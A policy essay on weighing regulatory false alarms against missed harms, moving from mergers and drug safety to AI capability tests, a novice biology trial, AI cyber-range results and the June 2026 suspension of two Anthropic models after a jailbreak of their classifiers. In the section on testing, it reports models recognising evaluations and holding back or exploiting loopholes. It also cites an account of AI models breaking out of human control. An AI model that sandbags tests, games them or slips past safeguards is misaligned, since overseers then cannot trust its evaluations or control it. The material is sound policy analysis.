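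Each camp also expects the other's mistakes to last longer than its own. According to Kwoka's *Reviving Merger Control* (2018), the Chicago School of economists expected new competitors to erode any market power a merger created, so wrongly allowing a merger would do only temporary harm. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, think the needless rule is the temporary mistake, because over-regulation "can be quickly caught".

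### How reversibility and lead time change the threshold

Suppose a product might cause a loss of 1,000. A study will settle whether it is dangerous, but the results are one period away, and a dangerous product has a 50 per cent chance of doing its harm before then. An authority can restrict the product for that period at a cost of 10 and decide again when the study reports. If p is the probability that the product is dangerous, the restriction is worthwhile when

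p × 0.5 × 1,000 > 10

The break-even probability is therefore 10/(0.5 × 1,000) = 2%.

Now suppose the authority can never lift the restriction, which will cost 50 in all. The break-even probability rises to roughly 50/(0.5 × 1,000) = 10%. The exact figure is slightly over 9%, because an authority that waits may still have to pay the remaining 40 for a later restriction if the study finds a danger.

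Without a study, the authority would have to make a permanent choice. If a dangerous product always causes its harm eventually, the break-even probability for a permanent restriction would be 50/1,000, or 5 per cent. The prospect of a study therefore strengthens the case for a temporary restriction and weakens the case for a permanent one. Someone who cites future research as a reason to act now and someone who cites it as a reason to wait can both be right if they mean different restrictions.

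The table shows what happens when the harm could come sooner or later than in the example.

| Chance that a dangerous product does its harm before the study reports | Break-even probability for a one-period restriction | Break-even probability for a permanent restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 36% |
| 50% | 2% | 9% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 5% |

The threshold varies more than thirtyfold, even though the possible loss is always 1,000. If advisers put the probability of danger at 4 per cent, the authority should impose a temporary restriction in the lower two rows, but not a permanent one in any row. Advisers arguing over whether the figure is 3 or 5 per cent would do better to find out how soon the harm could occur and whether the authority would really lift the restriction.

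An authority may not know in advance how long its measure will last. If it renews the one-period restriction four times, the restriction will have cost 50 in total. Even a measure that ends on time can do lasting damage, as the Janssen pause did.

The example assumes that the study will be conclusive. Suppose the chance of that is only one in five, and the authority would have to release the product if the study was inconclusive. Four times out of five, the restriction would only postpone the harm, and the break-even probability would rise from 2 per cent to 10 per cent. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to pause an AI model for more tests, since even the long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported had ambiguous results.

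Kwoka and fellow economist Tommaso Valletti apply similar reasoning to mergers in a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2026). Acting before a merger is cheaper but depends on a forecast. Acting afterwards allows the authority to use more information, but works only if it has an effective and affordable remedy. They conclude that authorities should be more aggressive beforehand where breaking up a company would be too difficult. For AI models, that argument applies most strongly to publishing the weights. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can still switch it off, so an agency could allow the developer to offer the model that way and postpone only publication of the weights. This would be less disruptive than stopping the release, though it would not help if an attacker got what they needed before the model was switched off.

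### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Judges and officials have often weighed the two mistakes without knowing how common either is. In a 2004 monopoly case, the Supreme Court warned that mistaken condemnations are "especially costly" but, as Kwoka notes, cited no figures. By contrast, Kades, a Justice Department official, took the word "may" in merger law to mean that Congress cared more about stopping harmful mergers than about allowing harmless ones.

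Hansen and Tickner tried to count the false alarms. They searched the literature, interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and compiled 88 cases that somebody had called an overreaction. They accepted a case as a false positive only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave "high confidence" (at least 67 per cent) that the suspected risk did not exist. They used evidence from reviews by international bodies where they could, then national reviews, then journal articles.

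| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 |
| The critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| False positive | 4 |

The review concludes that fear of false positives is misplaced. It does discredit many of the critics' examples of false positives, which included damage to the ozone layer and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer, but it is weak evidence that false positives are rare.

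Scientists can seldom show with high confidence that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in people. Under their definition of a false positive, a needless rule may therefore stay among the 32 unsettled cases permanently. If regulators had acted in all 32 cases and none of the risks were real, there would be 36 false positives instead of 4.

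Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier publication of Hansen and Tickner's study called risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. He argued that the publication treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, for example by counting the assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that dioxin was dangerous. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort some cases differently, but they stand by the main result.

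The sample is a bigger weakness than the sorting. The 88 cases are all disputed and come mostly from a handful of critics. They leave out both the precautions that everyone accepts and the needless rules that nobody complained about, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate. Hansen and Tickner also say that false positives are few compared with false negatives, but their chapter appeared in a European Environment Agency collection about late responses to early warnings, in which only five of the 34 case studies describe precautionary action.

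The four confirmed false positives show how such mistakes happen. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu virus that resembled the one behind the pandemic of 1918, and one of them died. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had the injection before the CDC suspended the programme that winter, after reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome, six of them fatal. The flu epidemic never came, and the syndrome was several times as common among vaccinated people as among unvaccinated people.

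Ford's vaccination programme was not necessarily a bad decision, even though the pandemic it prepared for never came. The 1957 flu pandemic killed about 70,000 Americans and cost the country $7 billion. In purely financial terms, and assuming that vaccination would have prevented the whole loss, the programme was worthwhile if the chance of a similar pandemic was above 2 per cent. Experts had reason to think the chance was higher, since they knew of no new strain that had appeared without causing a major epidemic.

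The officials may still have chosen the wrong precaution. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Nobody can take back an injection, so a stockpile would have kept more options open. Officials could then have used evidence such as an English study that infected six volunteers with the virus, four of whom developed only minor symptoms. But the head of the CDC feared that distribution would be too slow, as it had been in 1957, when doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the main outbreaks began.

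Another of the four cases undermines the claim that regulators catch needless restrictions quickly. In 1968 the FDA withdrew its permission to irradiate canned bacon, after a review of animal studies found effects such as fewer surviving offspring. The World Health Organization concluded in 1981 that irradiated food was safe, and the FDA began to approve new uses in 1983. Food companies had other ways to kill germs, which limited the damage, but the US Department of Agriculture estimated that irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry could save up to $50 million a year.

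### What became of the FDA's safety signals

Drug regulators keep better records of the harms they suspect. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (Dhodapkar et al., 2022) followed all 603 potential safety signals that the FDA reported from its database of suspected drug reactions between 2008 and 2019. By December 2021 the agency had resolved 413. It acted on 322 of these, nearly always by changing the drug's label, and took no action on the other 91.

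The researchers looked more closely at 82 signals from 2014 and 2015 to see whether the FDA had been right. The agency had resolved 76 of them. The researchers found relevant published research on 57 signals, and at least one study supported the FDA's action on only 17 of those. Sentinel, the FDA's own system for checking drug safety in medical data, had published relevant assessments of four signals, and none supported the agency's action.

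The other 40 decisions may still have responded to real risks. Most of the publications described individual patients or small groups, which can rarely confirm or refute a cause, and the FDA may have had evidence that it never published. The study also covers only signals the FDA had noticed, so it can't show what dangers the agency missed. Researchers quoted by HCPLive want the FDA to publish the available evidence and the basis for its judgements, which would make a proper audit possible. In the meantime, a high rate of unconfirmed label changes may be tolerable because a label change does little harm and the agency can reverse it, though the same rate would be alarming for drug withdrawals.

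### Mergers and later prices

Mergers are easier to assess because researchers can compare prices before and after. Kwoka gathered the existing studies of completed American mergers and tested a simple rule that presumes harm when a merger raises the HHI, an index of market concentration, by at least 200 points and brings it above 2,500. Prices rose after 86 per cent of the mergers that met both conditions, so at most 14 per cent would have been false positives. There were no false positives among mergers that left five or fewer significant competitors.

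But a merger could enter Kwoka's collection only if companies proposed it, the authorities let it through or failed to stop it, and a researcher chose to study it. Blocked mergers have no post-merger prices to study. Researchers may also have picked mergers that were in the news or likely to yield a publishable result.

*Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* (Vita, 2018) criticized an earlier book in which Kwoka argued that American authorities accept remedies that fail. Kwoka had reported that prices rose by an average of about 7 per cent after mergers in which companies had to sell part of the business, and 16 per cent where they only had to promise good conduct. The first average came from six cases and the second from four. Kwoka gave no standard errors, so readers could not tell whether the results were due to chance, and some cases in the wider sample dated from the 1970s.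 Removing one erroneous case lowered the first average to 5.6 per cent. Vita worked for the FTC, one of the agencies Kwoka criticized, but the objection about sample size is sound. A European review, *An Assessment of European Mergers* (Mariuzzo, Ormosi and Havell), found no average price rise after mergers with remedies and little sign of genuine mistakes by the authorities.

A better approach is to study every merger of a certain kind. Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman (2023) did this for American makers of packaged consumer goods in *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement*. Their sample covers 47 large deals in 129 product markets between 2006 and 2017, according to Kogod School of Business, where Stillerman teaches. The average effect on prices was close to zero, between a fall of 0.6 per cent and a rise of 1 per cent, but the effects of individual mergers varied widely.

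Bhattacharya and colleagues then used a model to infer how strict the authorities had been, and found that they behaved as if they challenged only mergers they expected to raise prices by more than about 5 or 6 per cent. Stricter enforcement would have stopped more of the mergers that raised prices and hardly any that lowered them, but it would have given the agencies much more work. That conclusion depends on the model, because nobody can observe what a blocked merger would have done to prices.

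Hospitals provide stronger evidence of false negatives. Brot, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Too Little Antitrust Enforcement in the US Hospital Sector?*, counted more than 1,000 hospital mergers between 2002 and 2020, of which the FTC acted against 13. The agency's own screening tools would have flagged about 200 of the mergers as likely to reduce competition meaningfully. Mergers of this kind between 2010 and 2015 raised prices by more than 5 per cent. The law required companies to report only about half of the predictably harmful mergers to the FTC, so part of the problem was that the agency might not hear about a merger in time, which a lower standard of proof would not fix.

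Wohlleben and Bernardini (2025) took a less favourable view of strictness in *The structural presumption in the 2023 US Merger Guidelines*. In their merger simulations, the lower thresholds that American authorities adopted in 2023 reduced false negatives but dramatically increased false positives. Their result depends on their assumptions about how companies compete, whereas the hospital study used real prices. On balance, the research suggests that American authorities have been too lenient with mergers in concentrated markets, but it provides little evidence about young markets, where there are few past prices to study.

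### Harms and benefits that nobody sees

When a precaution works, it looks unnecessary because the harm does not happen. If the 1976 virus had been deadly and the vaccine had stopped it, Americans would still have seen no epidemic. Researchers could recognise the programme as a false positive because most Americans never had the injection and the virus did not return anywhere else. They had no such comparison for products that a regulator kept off the market everywhere.

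The harms of precaution are hard to see too. Patients do not know about a drug that a company abandoned because it expected a refusal. Berkeley Policy Institute's *What do the numbers reveal on whether merger policy is ‘too permissive’* summarises a 2026 journal editorial that makes this point about mergers. Strict enforcement discourages some deals and leads companies to restructure others, and neither effect appears in a list of the authorities' decisions. The harm from false negatives can also go unnoticed, as the heart attacks from rofecoxib did for years.

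These biases push in different directions and nobody knows how large they are, so we can't assume they cancel out. Even a perfect count would not show which mistake is worse, because an authority following the cost-loss rule can be right to restrict many harmless products when the possible loss is large.

### What researchers could measure for AI

Nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe or the loss it would cause. The other quantities in the worked example are easier to study, and researchers could start now.

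Developers already postpone releases and withdraw models, and each time researchers could measure the harm done by the delay by finding out which customers switched to another model, which work stopped, and how much of it resumed. If most users switch within a day with little trouble, a month's pause does little harm. Governments could also keep a public list of provisional restrictions on AI with their expiry dates. Counting how many ended on time would test prof serious's fear that restrictions stay in place after the reasons for them are gone.

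Developers could also record how often extra testing changes a decision. Before each additional round, they would write down which results would lead them to release the model and which to hold it back. If the results nearly always fell between the two, pausing for more tests would have little option value, and an agency would need a better reason to pause. Lead time is harder to measure, but reports of misuse could show how long attackers usually take to get past a new model's safeguards.

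An agency that holds a model back can avoid some of the bias against successful precautions by letting approved researchers keep testing it in secure conditions. If better tests later showed that the model gave novices no useful help, the agency would know that its decision was a false positive. Developers could look for dangerous capabilities they had missed by running the same tests on older models that they released without special safeguards. These tests would find mistakes about what a model can do, which are easier to find than mistakes about what people would have done with it. For years, a model could be capable of helping a novice build a weapon before any novice tried.

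## Whether dangerous capabilities can be measured before they cause harm

An advance trigger works only if someone detects a dangerous capability before an attacker uses it. Developers and governments rely on tests for this, but predicting harm from a test score takes several inferences.

A model that answers virology questions well may still be unable to work out why an experiment failed. Even if it can, a novice may not know what to ask it, or may lack the manual skill to follow its advice. Its help causes harm only if someone attempts an attack and succeeds. The table shows what evidence exists for each step.

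| Step | Biological weapons | Cyber attacks |
|---|---|---|
| From test score to capability | Written questions and short exercises, which leave out most practical work | Complete attacks on simulated networks that nobody is defending |
| From capability to help for an attacker | A randomised trial with novices and mid-2025 models | Official reports of attackers using AI, with no comparison group |
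| From help to expected harm | Too few past attacks to count | Damage estimates that differ by a factor of ten |

Even a good test may support only a narrow conclusion. GPQA, a respected benchmark, has 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and experts with doctorates get only 65 per cent of them right. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, conclude that a high score is good evidence that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in those three sciences, but poor evidence for some developers' broader claim that their models can reason scientifically at graduate level.

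*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves. To estimate the risk, researchers can divide an attack into steps, as Anterola and colleagues do, and ask experts how much a model with a given score would raise the chance of success at each step. Engineers did something similar for nuclear reactors in 1975, but they knew how reactor parts could fail. Human attackers adapt, and records of past attacks seldom show what AI contributed.

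Most of these calculations also treat the steps as independent, which Jackson and colleagues think is rarely justified. Suppose an attack has five steps and a model succeeds at each of them half the time. If the steps are independent, the model completes the attack about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵). If one underlying skill determines all five, it completes the attack 50 per cent of the time.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

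The best public evidence on whether AI helps novices in a biology laboratory comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026). They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of experience with the relevant techniques. They randomly gave 77 participants access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone.

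The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. They worked without instruction, and with a harmless virus, on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors did not know which participants had used AI. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the software that normally screens for dangerous biology questions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

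The main measure of success was completing three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

Given that interval, the models probably did not triple the success rate, but they could have doubled or halved it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8 per cent of people would succeed without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Because so few succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

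Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of people with AI succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of those without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The researchers also tracked 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing how few people had finished, they combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95 per cent range 0.74 to 2.62).

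Whether these results are reassuring depends on the standard of proof. Anterola and colleagues suggested that safeguards might become mandatory if AI doubled an attacker's chance of success in at least a tenth of simulations. If the combined estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the models doubled success on a typical task is roughly 13 per cent. That would meet the threshold if the improvement carried through to a whole attack. For the three central tasks, the same analysis gave a multiplier of 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. This implies a chance of about 7 per cent, which would not meet the threshold. A trial that found no significant effect can therefore leave a precautionary regulator undecided.

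The success rates probably overstate what novices could do alone, because the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, and participants did the tasks separately, some in simplified form. The effect of AI might have been larger with more skilled users. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences, which novices could not recognise as wrong, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. But participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

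The trial also tested models that are now old. It began with models such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic now treats its leading models as having reached its lower biology threshold. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, but it is harder to guess how much they would help with handling cells and equipment. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

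### The simulated networks

Cyber attacks are easier to test because a model can carry out the whole attack itself. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, builds simulated networks to test this. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. The 32-step attack that Anterola and colleagues used takes place on this network. Human experts would need about 20 hours to complete it, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

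In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step AISI hack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the hack in six of ten attempts. The newer version also completed an attack on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten, in three of ten attempts.

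The institute then built harder networks with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. On 1 December the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved it without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt.

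The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that nobody was watching the network for intruders and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute also tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. The result still shows that the model can find and follow a route that the network's designers had not planned, but it does not show that a customer using the public version could break into a well-defended company. The model's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

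### How much warning a trigger gives

The institute's staff had thought Zero Energy would remain unsolved "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Their earlier forecasts had also been too slow. In November 2025 they estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every eight months, or almost tripling each year. By February 2026 they had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which implies nearly a sixfold increase each year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too.

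About eight months passed between the first complete attack on the weakly defended network and the announcement about the hardened one. A developer that tested its models every six months could have found that one model always failed on Zero Energy and, at the next round, that its successor always succeeded, in which case a warning threshold set at a 50 per cent success rate would have given no warning.

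Results can change abruptly even when the underlying skill improves smoothly. Suppose an attack has 20 independent steps and a model must succeed at every one. A model that is 90 per cent reliable at each step completes the attack 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰), and one that is 99 per cent reliable completes it 82 per cent of the time.

A set of separate problems can show a more gradual change. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, reports that the success rate on the company's hard challenges, which involve real software and hardware, rose from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". A trigger based on such scores, or on the number of steps completed, would probably give earlier warning than one based on complete attacks. OpenAI had some warning in August, when its preliminary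 tests could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's highest cyber threshold.

The warning must also leave people enough time to act. A developer can restrict its own model, but that helps much less once someone publishes the weights of an equally capable one. In 2025 the AI Security Institute found that models with published weights were six to ten months behind the best closed models at cyber tasks. By 2026 the gap was down to about four months, according to The Decoder, and the institute sees it as time for defenders to prepare. It cautions that the gap does not predict whether models with published weights will match the more recent jumps in capability.

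### What repeated failures can rule out

Until April 2026 no model had completed The Last Ones, which might have looked like good evidence that models could not do it. But a run of failures is weaker evidence than it seems. As with rare reactions in drug trials, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the true success rate. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with n failures, statisticians set that chance at 5 per cent:

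(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For all but small values of n, the solution is close to

p = 3/n

The "rule of three" gives the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval when a test has produced no successes.

| Attempts, all failures | The true success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Claude Opus 4.6 failed to complete The Last Ones in all ten of its attempts, but its true success rate could still have been as high as 26 per cent. This figure comes from the exact equation, because the shortcut is too rough for so few attempts. It is not far below the 30 per cent that Mythos Preview first achieved, so the average number of steps each model completed is much better evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead.

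Low success rates matter because an attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has about a one in five chance of failing 30 tests in a row. An attacker who used it 60 times would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, provided nobody noticed the failures. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run cost $50, and 60 attempts at that price would cost $3,000. Repeating a biological project would be much harder, because each attempt takes materials and weeks of work.

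The rule also assumes that the attempts are independent and that the tester uses the model as well as an attacker would. If a model fails 30 times because the tester gave it poor tools, 300 more attempts with the same tools will not reveal what it can do.

### When a test misses what a model can do

Tests can understate what a model is able to do, a problem researchers call under-elicitation, and the shortfall can be large. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. A cheap piece of software for running the models then closed the gap between Mythos and the others (Constantin, 2026, *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*). The original scores had measured the models and their tools together. Somebody may write better tools after a model's release, so a score that was accurate on release day can become too low even if the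 model hasn't changed.

Models can also respond differently because they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. A model that recognises a test and holds back will score too low, while one that finds a loophole may score too high without having the skill. Bengio and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. This is a particular problem for a developer that wants to prove a model safe, since a low score might mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it chose not to use it.

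### Do tests overstate or understate the danger?

Sceptics think that tests exaggerate the danger because they leave out obstacles that real attackers face. The Hong trial supports this view, since models that did very well on biology questions made little difference to novices in a laboratory. Experts who predicted the trial's results also expected too much, forecasting on average that 27 per cent of people with AI would complete the central tasks, compared with 12 per cent of people without it. Risk models that use expert estimates for the steps that tests leave out could contain errors of this size.

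Attackers may also have no use for a model's most advanced skills. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) argues that criminals want easy money and can still get it from weaknesses that have been public for years. They have little reason to look for new ones until the old ones stop working.

People who are more worried reply that tests only show what one group of testers managed with the tools they had, and that attackers may eventually do better. The institute's forecasts support this view because they underestimated the danger. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, described in ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), also supports it because OpenAI's models broke into a real company's systems.

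Evidence from actual attacks has recently given more support to those who are worried. On 22 September, software makers were fixing weaknesses at a record rate, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The position was much the same on 3 November, when the NCSC's head warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

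The increase had therefore begun while officials were still reporting no comparable rise in attacks overall. These statements could both be true if some attackers used AI for attacks they would have made anyway. But they suggest that a regulator who waits for attack statistics will learn about a change some months late.

The attacks partly support Sanabria. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and that the attackers' tools gave them no capability they could not already have obtained. Attackers were combining ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, which made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. A trigger tied to Zero Energy would have come too late to prevent this kind of harm, because the attackers did not need a model that could beat a hardened network. After the December result, the NCSC's *A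 major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

The sceptics have the better evidence on biology for the models of mid-2025, but a regulator can learn little from it about current models. One can no longer reasonably doubt that the best models can carry out a complex cyber attack on their own. It is still unclear how much harm these models add once defenders respond and developers restrict access.

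### Studies that could settle the dispute

A repeat of the Hong trial with current models would be the most useful study for biology, but it would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as the original, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. Researchers could use fewer people if the main measure were progress through the intermediate steps. They should also include people with science degrees and practice in using AI, since Anthropic's lower threshold concerns people with a basic technical background. If those people did no better with a current model than with the internet, the case that written tests overstate the danger would be much stronger.

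For cyber attacks, the institute could run Zero Energy again with a security team watching and without the setup error. A sharp fall in the success rate would support the sceptics. Researchers could also ask people with moderate hacking skills to attack a defended network, giving a randomly chosen half of them a current model. This would measure how much a model helps an attacker, which a test of the model alone does not.

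To find out how much ordinary tests miss, a developer could give an outside team several months to get the best possible performance from models the developer had already tested. If the outside team's scores were usually close to the developer's, regulators could trust low scores more. If they were usually far higher, regulators would need to set the warning threshold well below the dangerous level of capability.

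Researchers could also check old test scores against later attacks to see whether higher scores were followed by more harm. Jackson and colleagues expect this to be difficult because sources differ widely in how they report damage. They also warn that records of attacks made without AI will become scarce as attackers adopt it, so researchers may have to recruit volunteers to measure AI's contribution. Even volunteers may not provide a clean comparison. The Hong trial blocked AI tools on the internet group's devices, but four of the 76 people in that group admitted to using them occasionally.

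## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

When tests cannot establish how dangerous a model is, an authority may have to restrict it on thin evidence and correct itself later. The US government did this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two Anthropic models that were already in use. It acted because of what the models might enable. Anthropic said it knew of no case in which bypassing its safeguards had led to harm.

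### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as better at finding and exploiting software weaknesses than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

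Within days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way round Fable's safeguards and told the company. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and that they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking capabilities of every leading model. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

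At 5.21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to let any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, use either model anywhere in the world. The requirement applied "until further notice", with civil and criminal penalties for violations, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 pm it had switched off both models for everyone.

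Talks in Washington deadlocked the following Tuesday. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, though he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after eighteen days, and Fable became publicly available again on 1 July.

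### What the evidence showed

According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the weakness. The two sides disagreed about how much this mattered and about what happened on 12 June. The table draws on Axios' reporting and Rozenshtein's summary in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

| | The administration's account | Anthropic's account |
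|---|---|---|
| What the bypass unlocked | The "operability of a cyber weapon", in the words of David Sacks, a White House adviser | A few minor weaknesses, already known, that other public models could also find |
| Contact before the letter | Officials spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable | The government phoned at 1 pm with a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat |
| Why the letter followed | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model | The government misunderstood a narrow finding that could not justify a recall |

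Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could find the same weaknesses, and that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

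This is good evidence that what Amazon obtained added little to what attackers already had. It does not fully answer the government's worry about what might come next. Amazon's report convinced officials that people would soon get past Fable's safeguards and reach its more dangerous skills, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. Even a narrow bypass shows that the safeguards have a gap, and the model behind them was more capable than any in Anthropic's comparison. Anthropic thought somebody would probably find a "universal" jailbreak eventually, one that unlocks a wide range of skills, although testers had not found one in thousands of hours. The decision depended on how likely someone was to find one in the few weeks before a repair, and neither side published an estimate.

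The bypass also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to get round and was available only to vetted users. An earlier dispute may explain it. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had given about 50 organisations access to an earlier Mythos model, beyond the 111 the administration had approved. Officials suspected one of the 50, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. The National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch. If so, Amazon's finding hastened an order that some officials already wanted for another reason.

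It is unclear who in the government assessed the risk. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that administers export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the department, according to S&P Global (2026). Commerce published neither an assessment nor the letter, which Bloomberg obtained and printed on 16 June. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is a second-hand account from an interested party, and strong safeguards can still have a serious gap. But it makes the lack of a published assessment more important, because the government's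 own testers may have thought better of the safeguards than the officials who issued the order.

### An export law used as a recall power

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Such letters take effect at once and need no public consultation. Commerce has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The Anthropic letter cited a rule on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

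The main legal difficulty is that someone who uses a model over the internet never receives it, because the weights stay on the developer's servers. Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter restricted citizens of every foreign country and did not identify any military use that the models would make possible.

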